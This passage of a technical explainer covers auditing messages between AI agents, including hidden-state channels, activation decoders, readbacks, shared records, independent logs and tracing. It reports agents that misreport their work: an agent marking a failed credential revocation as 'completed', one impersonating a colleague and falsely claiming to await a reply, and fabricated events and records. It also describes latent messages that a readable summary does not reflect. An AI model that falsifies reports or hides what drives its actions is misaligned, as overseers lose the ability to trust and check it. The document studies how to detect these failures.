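The prompts alone improved on the single agent, but the latent thoughts made the system worse. Most of the loss was in programming. On the coding benchmark MBPP+, the 8B model fell from 74 to 26 percent, and many of its programs were invalid or unreadable to the grading software. The experiment used one random seed, but the losses were statistically significant on four of the seven benchmarks for each model.

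Much of the 8B model's loss comes from the alignment matrix, the matrix $W_a \approx W_{\text{out}}^{\dagger} W_{\text{in}}$ with which LatentMAS converts hidden states into inputs. In Qwen3-4B, the matrix that reads tokens in and the one that scores tokens for output are the same, so

$$W_a \approx W^{\dagger} W = I$$

The identity matrix *I* leaves every vector unchanged, which is why removing $W_a$ made little difference to this model. Qwen3-8B has two separate matrices. Yang and colleagues measured how badly the conversion misses the embeddings:

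$$\frac{\lVert W_{\text{out}} W_a - W_{\text{in}} \rVert}{\lVert W_{\text{in}} \rVert} = 0.919$$

A matrix of zeros would score exactly 1, so the conversion is barely better than none. Removing the conversion brought the 8B model almost back to its result without latent thoughts. Random vectors of the same size as the latent thoughts did equally well, at 81.4 percent, so the content of the thoughts seems to have contributed little on these benchmarks.

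The 4B model's losses need another explanation. Its accuracy fell from 79.5 percent with one latent step per agent to 64.3 percent with 80 steps. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that later latent thoughts disturb the model because they carry less information about the question but remain as large as real embeddings.

*On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), similarly found that replacing the learned matrix with the identity matrix caused no statistically significant loss on any of three reasoning benchmarks. In maths and science, removing the transfer between agents altogether did no harm and sometimes helped.

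Code was the exception, with latent collaboration doing better than a single agent, although agents that wrote text did much better still. A random matrix with similar mathematical properties also beat the original. The gain over a single agent conflicts with the results of Yang and colleagues, who measured large losses on code even against a single agent, so the value of latent messages for programming remains an open question.

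The ICML study calls the matrix "learned" and "trained", which makes the result sound more surprising than it is. Zou and colleagues describe LatentMAS as training-free, and its software calculates the matrix from the model's existing weights. For a model like Qwen3-4B, replacing the matrix with the identity hardly changes anything.

### Hidden messages between diffusion models

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov et al., 2026) provides some of the best evidence for real transfer. A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills in and revises the whole text over several steps, whereas most language models write from left to right. In this system, a small trained network compresses the sender's hidden states into four vectors of 128 numbers each, and another feeds them to the receiver. The language models themselves don't change.

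The researchers split the information needed for three tasks between two agents:

- **Lookup chains.** Each agent has some of the facts in a chain of two to four. The agents run on Tiny-A2D, a small model.
- **Code table.** One agent knows which of ten codes it needs, and the other has the table of codes. The request has to travel to the second agent and the code has to travel back. The agents run on the larger Dream-7B.
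- **QASC.** In these science questions with eight options, two facts together lead to the answer, and each agent has one of them. The agents again run on Dream-7B.

Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Task | No message | Right messages | Messages from another example | One late message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup chains | 8.6 | 72.9 | 9.3 | not tested |
| Code table | 9.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 10.8 |
| QASC | 72.6 | 80.8 | 46.8 | 87.8 |

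In the lookup task, accuracy stayed near chance when the sender's message was replaced with zeros, random numbers or the receiver's own message. The researchers then changed a single fact on the sender's side and left the receiver's input alone. The receiver changed its answer in 89.4 percent of cases, and in 72.9 percent it chose the answer that the new fact implied. In the code task, it chose the answer that the new fact implied every time. These results are very hard to explain unless the message carried the fact.

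Timing also mattered. A single late message failed in the code task because the second agent learned too late which code to look up. On QASC, one late message beat four rounds of exchange by 7 points, perhaps because each agent could make sense of its own fact before receiving a message.

The difference between right and wrong messages on QASC is 34.0 points, with a 95 percent interval from 30.7 to 37.2. But the right messages improved on silence by only 8.2 points, and the other 25.8 points are harm from the wrong ones. The software chose the wrong messages from questions with a different correct option, and training had encouraged each message to preserve the answer's label. The sender may therefore have transmitted little more than its choice among eight options, which takes at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. That would still be communication, but much less than a transfer of reasoning.

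Gazzaev and colleagues trained the channel separately for each kind of task, and early attempts to reuse it on a different task brought no detectable benefit. They also did not compare the channel with having agents exchange the same facts in text.

The negative results for LatentMAS come from benchmarks where every agent can read the whole question. In the diffusion experiments and in Cheng and colleagues' name-matching task, the receiver lacked information that only the sender had. The findings are therefore compatible, since latent messages can carry facts that receivers can use, but a higher benchmark score doesn't show that this happened. The shop's situation is closer to the tasks that split information between agents. However, those tasks used short facts and questions with definite answers, and a real order may depend on a much longer and messier context.

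### Turning hidden states into text

A swap can show that a latent message mattered, but not what it conveyed. For that, an auditor needs some way to read it.

Probes can predict one chosen property from hidden states. Zheng and colleagues used them to find the decisive step in a trace. In *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?*, another ICML 2026 study, probes on a system of four latent agents identified the task and each agent's role almost perfectly. This is less impressive than it sounds, because agents with different roles normally have different prompts, and the hidden states depend on the prompt.

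The probes also predicted, to some extent, whether an answer would be correct. But this signal was equally present when a single agent worked alone, so it came from the underlying model rather than from collaboration. The agents' hidden states were also highly redundant with one another. For an auditor, a probe that detects correctness in a latent message is evidence of signalling, but it doesn't show whether the agents pooled their knowledge.

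Yang and colleagues tested how long information lasts by using probes to identify the narrow subject area of graduate-level science questions from the planner's hidden states. For Qwen3-8B, macro-F1 (where 100 is perfect) rose from 44 to 62 when the probe received the first twenty states behind a written message instead of one. For latent thoughts, the same change lowered it from 47 to 23. A probe given only zeros scored 6. Later latent thoughts thus seem to add more noise than detail, at least for this kind of probe.

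*HyLaT* (2026) looked at which parts of a message the receiver's model attends to. Its agents exchanged both text and latent tokens, and in the second round their latent output attended mainly to the other agent's latent tokens. The paper acknowledges that attention alone is not a causal explanation.

A probe can answer only the question someone trained it for. Vocabulary projection is more open-ended. It multiplies a hidden state *h* by the model's output matrix, as the model does when it picks its next token:

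$$\text{scores} = h\,W_{\text{out}}^{\top}$$

The auditor then reads the highest-scoring tokens. If "Friday" and "Monday" score far above everything else, the state probably relates to a day. But the list doesn't show whether the sender was proposing Friday or ruling it out. An expression such as "retro game console" also spans several tokens, so it can't appear as a single entry. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that scores whole expressions from a list of candidates.

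Researchers can sometimes recover a whole line of reasoning. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) deals with single models that reason in hidden states instead of words. On logic problems, these models could almost always reach the same answer without their latent tokens. Where the tokens were necessary, the researchers recovered the expected reasoning for up to 65 to 93 percent of the correct answers. When they didn't know the expected reasoning in advance, they could find verified reasoning for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. This limits the method's use in auditing, because auditors mostly investigate wrong answers.

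### Decoders that make things up

A trained decoder is a language model that takes a hidden state as input and describes it in sentences. This form of output is the most convenient for an auditor, but also the easiest to trust too much.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* with a sentence about an awards ceremony that Carl Reiner hosted on 9 March 2002. A decoder may reduce it to "an award ceremony was held", or it may produce a fluent sentence with the wrong date or host. A language model can fill in details missing from the hidden state with what such sentences usually contain.

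They compared several decoders on texts of up to 64 tokens. Each decoder received only the hidden state at the last token, and a judge model scored how well its output answered questions about the text's general meaning and its details. For hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B, the combined scores out of 1 were:

| Decoder | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | none | 0.03 |
| SelfIE | none | 0.12 |
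| Activation Oracle | questions and answers | 0.42 |
| LatentQA | questions and answers | 0.48 |
| UAV | questions and answers | 0.49 |
| AVPO, the researchers' own method | reconstructing the text, then preferring better versions | 0.62 |

AVPO first tries to reconstruct the text behind the hidden state, and a separate model then answers questions from that reconstruction alone, so an auditor can inspect the intermediate text. But judging by its score, even AVPO misses or gets wrong a lot, and in 37 percent of its outputs at least half the four-word sequences were repetitions. The same model supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, so AVPO may partly have learned to produce text that this model scores highly.

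Natural language autoencoders include a built-in check. One part describes the hidden state in English, and another turns the description back into a vector (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). If that vector is close to the original hidden state, the description must have preserved something about it.

A description can pass this kind of check and still be wrong in some details. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used such a check to compare true descriptions with false ones. The true description beat descriptions of other hidden states in all 320 comparisons. Against fluent descriptions with one, two or four false claims, it won only 56 to 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

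The geometry helps to explain this. Changing one token in a description turned the reconstructed vector by 1.6 degrees, while the vector reconstructed from an unedited description was 22 degrees from the original. If a decoder reports "20 lamps reserved" where the message contained 30, the reconstruction will probably look about as good as it would with the correct number.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that more training on reconstruction made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added unsupported details. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, trains the decoder on the range of hidden states that fit a description instead of a single one. It kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

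A decoder can also give the right answer without getting it from the hidden states. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) shows that on some existing tests, a model given only the original text can answer as well as a decoder given the hidden states. Similarly, the critic that wrote "koilonychia" after receiving a StateBridge message may not have taken the word from the message.

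### One change for the decoder and the receiver

When an auditor decodes a latent message into a sentence, the decoder may have added information that was not in the message, or the message may have contained information that the receiver did not use. The auditor can test for both by changing a fact that the sender read.

Suppose the shop needs 30 lamps. Its planning agent reads a stock record that shows 10 and passes a latent message to the purchasing agent, which orders 20. A decoder describes the message as "10 lamps in stock". To check this, the auditor would:

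1. Rerun the planning agent with the record changed to show 20 lamps and everything else the same, and save the new latent message.
2. Give the old and the new message to the decoder, with the same instructions and without the stock record.
3. Give each message to the purchasing agent several times, always from the same starting point. The agent must have no other way to see the record.

If the message carried the figure and the purchasing agent used it, the order should fall from 20 lamps to 10. The combinations would mean the following:

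| Decoder reports the new figure | Order changes to 10 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The message carried the figure, and the purchasing agent used it |
| Yes | No | The message carried the figure, but the purchasing agent did not use it |
| No | Yes | The purchasing agent used the figure, but the decoder missed it and may have guessed before |
| No | No | Nothing shows that the message carried the figure |

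Both halves of this test have precedents. Gazzaev and colleagues changed a fact and watched the receiver, while *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* describes swapping the hidden state but keeping the same list of candidate expressions, to see whether their ranking changes. No study described here combines the two for messages between agents. Most of the decoders were trained and tested on hidden states from ordinary text, so they may do worse on latent thoughts.

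The auditor has to choose a change that calls for a different action. If the shop needed only 5 lamps, the purchasing agent would order nothing with either figure, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that it had ignored the message. The test also covers only the changed fact. If the decoder's output also includes a delivery on Friday, the auditor has to change the delivery date and run the test again.

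## Making exchanges between agents easier to audit

Swaps and reruns let an auditor work out afterwards what a message did, but they take many model calls and depend on records a company may not have kept. A company can also set up its agents so that each exchange leaves better evidence, using the practices below, which help with different parts of the four audit questions.

| Practice | What it helps to establish | What it adds |
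|---|---|---|
| Readback | What each side took the request to mean | Extra messages before the receiver acts |
| Declared acts and evidence | What the sender meant, and what supports it | Longer messages and formatting errors |
| Versioned shared state | Which facts each agent was using | A check before each change, and some repeated work |
| Belief records | What an agent concluded from a message | Text that the agent updates as it works |
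| Log reconciliation | Whether claimed actions took place | A second log that the agent can't write to |
| Tracing | What the agents did, and in what order | Storage, but no extra tokens |

Most of the experiments described here measure how well agents complete tasks, but a practice that raises task success doesn't necessarily make failures easier to find. Two tests of independent logs measure more directly whether false claims and records are detected.

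### Clarification and readback

In a readback, the receiver restates a request before acting on it, as pilots do with instructions from air traffic control. The sender then compares the restatement with the intended request.

A readback helps only if it is more specific than the request. The agents in Zeng and colleagues' basket experiment often repeated whole descriptions, and their partners still picked the wrong baskets. If the supplier agent answered "I will hold twenty units until Friday", the two agents could still mean different things. The supplier agent could instead state the values it is about to enter in the stock system: "I will reserve 20 single items until 23:59 on Friday 9 October." If it doesn't know one of these values, it has to ask. Software can also block the tool call if the values in the call differ from the readback.

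The sender may itself have the wrong request. In 10 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate, a manager agent gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different task. Reading the task back to the manager would have confirmed the wrong task, so the team would have needed to check it against the user's original words.

*Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026) tests agents that question a customer about what a database query should do. The test includes a readback, in which another model compares each line of the agent's submitted requirements with the customer's facts. The corrections go on to the next stage, but the agent's score reflects its original list. An auditor would also want the original and the corrections kept separate, because overwriting the original would hide the misunderstanding.

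Software can also look for gaps in a message by comparing it with what the receiver knows. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026), a model reads a reply and the requester's context, then lists the questions the requester would need answered to understand the reply. The model must quote a passage that answers each question, and any question left without a quote counts as a gap. The software also looks for identifiers that appear in the sender's private context but not in the requester's. A check like this could flag "SF lamps" for an agent that had never seen the term explained.

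A readback and its confirmation are short, but each requires a model call that also processes the agent's context. With 10,000 tokens of context on each side, the two calls would process about 20,000 input tokens, although caching can avoid most of the recomputation. It therefore makes sense to save readbacks for actions that are expensive or hard to undo. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026) aims to predict how likely a particular receiver is to misinterpret a message before it is sent, so that agents can ask questions where they matter most.

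A readback can settle what a message means, but not whether it is true. Telling receivers to verify messages is no substitute for evidence. In experiments by Li and colleagues, that instruction made receivers harder to persuade of both right and wrong answers.

### Declaring the act and the evidence

A message can have separate fields for the act it performs, its claim, the evidence, the source of that evidence and the time of the observation. FIPA-ACL already labelled acts. *GenCoord* (2026) combines such labels with ordinary language. Its agents freely discuss how to divide the work, but must put a proposal inside a COMMIT marker that lists each agent's tasks. The partner accepts with an ACCEPT_COMMIT marker that refers to the proposal. An auditor can search for the pair of markers instead of deciding whether "sounds good" was an agreement. The prompts teach the format with four worked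 examples, which add input tokens.

A fixed format doesn't reliably improve results. *CypherMAS* (2026) tested how well eleven models routed messages through networks of agents, using either strict tool calls or free text. Free text raised the average success rate for seven models and lowered it for four. With free text, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from 1 to 48 percent when the agents formed a star, but stayed near zero when they formed a ring.

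The format's effect on the number of model calls also varied by model. In a chain of agents, Qwen3.6-27B needed 549 calls with the strict format and 1,156 with free text, because wordy requests led to more rounds of confirmation. GLM-5.2 needed more calls with the strict format (1,248) than with free text (573). A company would have to measure the effect with its own models.

Structured output can also use more tokens and produce invalid messages. *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (2026) reports averages of 1,319 tokens for structured tool calls and 905 for tool requests in plain language. Two of its 14 models got nothing right in the structured format, mostly because they failed to write valid JSON. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, did much better with the structured format. These were calls to tools, so the figures are only a rough guide to messages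 between agents.

Structured messages may help developers who adjust the agents' instructions. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) compared free messages, messages with slots for status, evidence, confidence and next step, and messages whose slots allowed only a limited set of values. Automatically optimising the prompts improved results by 1.6, 2.4 and 4.3 points respectively. Each gain is measured against the same format before optimisation, so the figures don't show which format started out better.

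A correctly filled message can still omit the fact the receiver needs. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) checked 4,992 messages from each of two Qwen models, and every one followed the rules on format and length. In one test, the sender had to choose rows from a table without knowing which row the receiver would need. A simple program fitted seven rows into 64 tokens and included the needed row in 29 of 100 cases. The smaller model sent 2.8 rows on average and included the needed row in 10 cases.

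Some omissions came from the rules. In another test, the first speaker had three relevant facts. Stating them would have taken 19 of its 21 tokens, but its planning guide allowed at most two facts. With 32 tokens per sender and a guide allowing four facts, agents using a different procedure answered all 60 questions. A company that designs a form for its agents should therefore check what the form leads them to leave out.

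The fields can also contain false values. *DecepEval* (2026) shows a record from a test meant to induce false reports. An agent had failed to withdraw a login credential but set the completion state to "completed", although another field showed that independent verification was "not_completed". A simple rule can catch this contradiction, but if both fields had been falsely set to "completed", an auditor would have needed evidence from outside the message.

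The source field looks like a promising way to catch ungrounded claims. In Wang and colleagues' sample, the annotating model labelled source records as the most direct remedy in 20 of the 95 runs, more often than any other control. Most of those runs involved an invented fact, which a rule against storing claims without a source would have rejected. However, these labels came from a model, and nobody reran the agents with the rule in place. An agent also needs a way to obtain evidence. Pitre and colleagues found that retrieval tools cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 percent on two benchmarks that require facts from several documents, whereas increasing the number of agents from three to seven made no significant difference.

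### A versioned shared state

Agents can refer to one current record instead of copying descriptions into their messages. *CodeCRDT* (2025) traces the idea of shared records to the blackboard systems of around 1980, in which programs solved a problem by reading and changing a common store.

*CoAgent* (2026) explains that when an agent reads a value from a shared record, that value stays in the agent's context even after the record changes. To keep the agent up to date, the software has to make it read the record again or notify it of the change.

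Version numbers show when an agent needs to reread a shared record. Suppose two sales agents read version 7 of a stock record, which lists 20 lamps. One promises 15 lamps to a customer, and the software updates the record to version 8, with 5 left. When the other agent tries to promise 10, its request cites version 7, so the software rejects it and the agent has to read the record again. Without the check, the shop would have promised 25 lamps.

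A reference such as "order file, version 12" takes only a few tokens, although the receiver still has to read the parts of the file it needs. A rejected change also makes the agent repeat some work. *S-Bus* (2026) reports that common agent frameworks, including LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI, don't define which agent may change which part of a shared state, and that they detect conflicts afterwards, if at all.

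The software should record which version an agent read, because the agent may misreport it. Even then, an auditor learns only whether the agent had the current facts. In Yao, Zou and Hawkins's game, sharing both agents' project details nearly eliminated mismatched beliefs but did not produce better plans.

### Explicit belief records

A belief record is a short text in which an agent keeps track of what it takes to be true. If the buyer agent's record contained "20 units reserved; source: reply m-18", an auditor could look up m-18, find only "Noted", and see where the mistake began.

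The best-known experiment is an early one. Li, Chong and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*, had teams of three agents search five rooms for bombs and defuse them. Each agent had only some of the wire cutters, saw only its own room, and learned about the rest from messages. In one condition, the agents updated a written belief state after each observation. The results for GPT-4 were:

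| Measure | Without belief state | With belief state |
|---|---|---|
| Team score (maximum 90) | 90 | 90 |
| Rounds needed | 28.3 | 12.3 |
| Valid actions | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Correct about own knowledge | 80.0% | 97.2% |
| Correct about a teammate's knowledge | 60.0% | 80.1% |

The share of invalid actions fell from 28.2 to 13.9 percent, which is the reduction of 50.7 percent that the researchers report:

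$$\frac{28.2 - 13.9}{28.2} \approx 0.507$$

The study had only three trials per condition. The agents also kept only the last two rounds of history, so the belief state served as their long-term memory. Current models can take in far more text, so they may gain much less from a belief state.

If an agent rewrites a 150-token record after each of 30 steps, it produces 4,500 extra tokens, though it might offset some of them by finishing sooner, as the GPT-4 teams did. The record is also model output, and it may not reflect what determines the agent's actions. To check, an auditor can change one entry, rerun the agent and see whether its next action changes.

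### Checking claims against independent logs

When an agent claims to have sent a message or received approval, the best evidence is a log that the agent can't write to. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was located. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The chat system's delivery log would have exposed the mistake after the first message, as long as the auditor checked who received the messages and didn't just count them.

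The comparison has to go both ways. If *A* is the set of actions in the agent's log and *G* the set in the independent log, the auditor looks for entries in

$$A \setminus G \quad \text{and} \quad G \setminus A$$

An entry in $A \setminus G$ is an action the agent reported but the other system has no record of. An entry in $G \setminus A$ is an action that took place but doesn't appear in the agent's log.

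*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Yue Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email. The agent's log contains three emails and a valid signature, but the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The signature authenticates the three entries but doesn't show whether a fourth is missing, so the agent's log alone can never establish that a person approved every email. One email with no recorded approval is enough to refute the claim, provided the approval log is complete.

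In a preprint that Yue Zhao and colleagues cite, researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software kept. Protecting that log against later changes exposed none of them, while a log kept outside the software exposed all 28. The outside log covers only the channels routed through it, which is also a reason to give agents a monitored channel.

*PCM* builds this kind of evidence into the message. The agent's tool calls go through a separate service, which keeps a log that the agent can't alter. If the agent reports that its tests passed, for example, it attaches the relevant log entries, and the service signs the message. The receiver's software then rates the claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim supported only by the agent's own report is rated unproven.

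Bravish Ghosh, who designed the protocol, tested it on 926 messages from real runs. Of these, 712 contained something false, such as an invented event, an altered record or an expired permission.

| What the receiver checks | False messages accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Nothing, as in plain A2A | 712 |
| Only the service's signature | 643 |
| The checks of three existing protocols together | 365 |
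| The full PCM evidence | 10 |

All ten cases involved out-of-date evidence. For example, a sender cited a program's passing test results after somebody had changed the code and the tests had failed. The receiver can reduce this risk by rejecting evidence older than a set limit.

Ghosh built both the protocol and the benchmark, and modelled the existing protocols from their specifications instead of running them. PCM also missed two of the four targets Ghosh had set in advance, since it accepted some false messages and proved 97.4 percent of honest claims, short of the 99 percent target. Its overhead was modest. A message with one claim took up about 4 to 6 kilobytes, the sender waited about a second for the evidence, and the receiver needed about a millisecond to check the message. The evidence need not use any tokens, because the language model doesn't have to read it.

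An approval also has to match the request it supports. An early version of PCM let a receiver accept a person's approval of a $5 refund as support for a $50 refund, until Ghosh added a rule that compares the values.

### Tracing a request across several agents

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its conventions for generative AI define common names for data about models and agents, so that tools from different companies can read the same records.

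The basic record is a span, which covers one operation, such as a model call, a tool call or an agent run. It contains the start and end times, any error, and IDs for the span, its parent (the span that started it) and the whole trace. The conventions for generative AI add details such as the names of the model and agent, the conversation ID and the token count. Recording the text of messages is optional because it can be long and may contain private data. Without the text, an auditor might learn that the supplier agent gave a very short answer but not that the answer was "Noted".

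To join spans from two agents, the buyer's software adds the trace ID and the ID of its current span to the request. The supplier's software reuses the trace ID and records the buyer's span as the parent:

| Span | Operation | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buyer agent runs | none |
| 2 | Buyer agent sends the request | 1 |
| 3 | Supplier agent runs | 2 |
| 4 | Supplier agent calls its model | 3 |
| 5 | Supplier agent calls "reserve_stock" | 3 |

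If span 5 is missing, the supplier agent may never have made the reservation. If the supplier's server passes the same trace ID to the warehouse company, an auditor can connect tasks t-88 and w-203 without the supplier's private mapping. This works only if every company in the chain forwards the ID, keeps its spans and shares them, but many store only a sample of their traces.

On a shared message board, an agent may act after reading posts from five others, so recording one parent span is not enough. OpenTelemetry allows a span to link to several earlier spans, but developers have to create the links. Neither a parent nor a link establishes that a message influenced the receiver. Each company's spans also come from its own software, so they are not independent evidence.

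### The buyer's request rewritten

With these practices in place, the buyer agent could send this instead of "Hold twenty units until Friday":

```json
{
  "id": "m-17",
  "act": "request",
  "action": "reserve_stock",
  "product": "P-204",
  "quantity": 20,
  "unit": "single item",
  "until": "2026-10-09T23:59:00+01:00",
  "order_file_version": 12
}
```

The supplier agent first reads the request back, and the buyer agent confirms it. After the reservation, the supplier agent replies:

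```json
{
  "id": "m-18",
  "in_reply_to": "m-17",
  "act": "accept",
  "claim": "20 single items of P-204 reserved until 23:59 on 9 October",
  "source": "stock system",
  "evidence": "R-5521",
  "observed_at": "2026-10-05T09:13:40Z"
}
```

The two companies would have to agree on these fields, and the exchange now takes a few hundred tokens instead of about ten. The supplier's software should copy the reservation number and the time from the stock system, since a language model could make them up.

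| Earlier failure | What would now reveal it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agents disagree about "hold" | The action field and the readback | Both agents misunderstand what the shop's staff wanted |
| The buyer agent takes "Noted" as a promise | The lack of an "accept" message | The supplier agent writes "accept" carelessly |
| The supplier agent uses an old order file | The version number | The current file contains a mistake |
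| The supplier agent reports a reservation it never made | No entry R-5521 in the stock system | R-5521 belongs to another order, and nobody compares the details |
| The supplier cancels the reservation on Wednesday | A new check before the buyer relies on it | The buyer agent relies on Monday's evidence |
| The buyer agent leaves out an important condition | A required field, if the form has one | Nobody thought to include such a field |

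The buyer still can't verify R-5521 without access to the supplier's stock system or a signed record from it. PCM would need an extension to provide that record, because its four claim types cover tests, approvals, files and connections to websites, but not reservations.

### Text checkpoints and tensor logs for latent channels

Agents that exchange hidden states can still use text at the handoffs that matter most. If a planner, a critic and a refiner prepare an order in sequence for a purchasing agent, a company might require text only for the last handoff. In Fu and colleagues' timing test, a model took 1.3 seconds to write about 80 tokens. For messages of that length, text would add 1.3 seconds at the last handoff alone, or 3.9 seconds across all three.

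At such a checkpoint, the receiver should get the text without the latent message. If the sender passes on its hidden states and also writes a summary for the log, the two need not match. Suppose *s* is the sender's internal state, *L* the latent message, *T* the summary and *a* the receiver's action:

$$L = g(s), \qquad T = f(s), \qquad a = h(L)$$

The summary and the latent message both come from the sender's state, but only the latent message affects the action. For example, the refiner's KV cache might include an old stock record of 30 lamps and a new one of 10. The refiner's summary gives only the correct figure, 10, but the purchasing agent uses the 30. The auditor would read an accurate summary and still not know why the order was too small.

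A receiver that gets both the text and latent versions of a message may rely on the latent one, so reading the text may not be enough to audit the exchange. An auditor can test this by keeping the text the same and swapping the latent message. If the receiver's action changes, the text didn't include everything the receiver used. Sending only text lets the auditor read everything the receiver got from the sender, but the receiver loses whatever the sender left out.

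For the remaining handoffs, a company can save the tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up the latent messages. To replay a handoff, an auditor also needs the archived models and adapters, the receiver's context and the settings for choosing tokens. In the earlier example with Qwen3-8B, saving only what each agent added took 442 megabytes per task. At 10,000 tasks a day, that is about 4.4 terabytes a day, or 44 gigabytes for a random 1 percent of the tasks. The sample would usually miss the task a customer later complains about, so the company could keep everything for a few days and only the sample after that.

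A 32-byte hash, a short fingerprint of the data, would reveal any later change to a saved tensor. But it can't replace the tensor, because even a tiny rounding difference in a recomputed cache produces a different hash.
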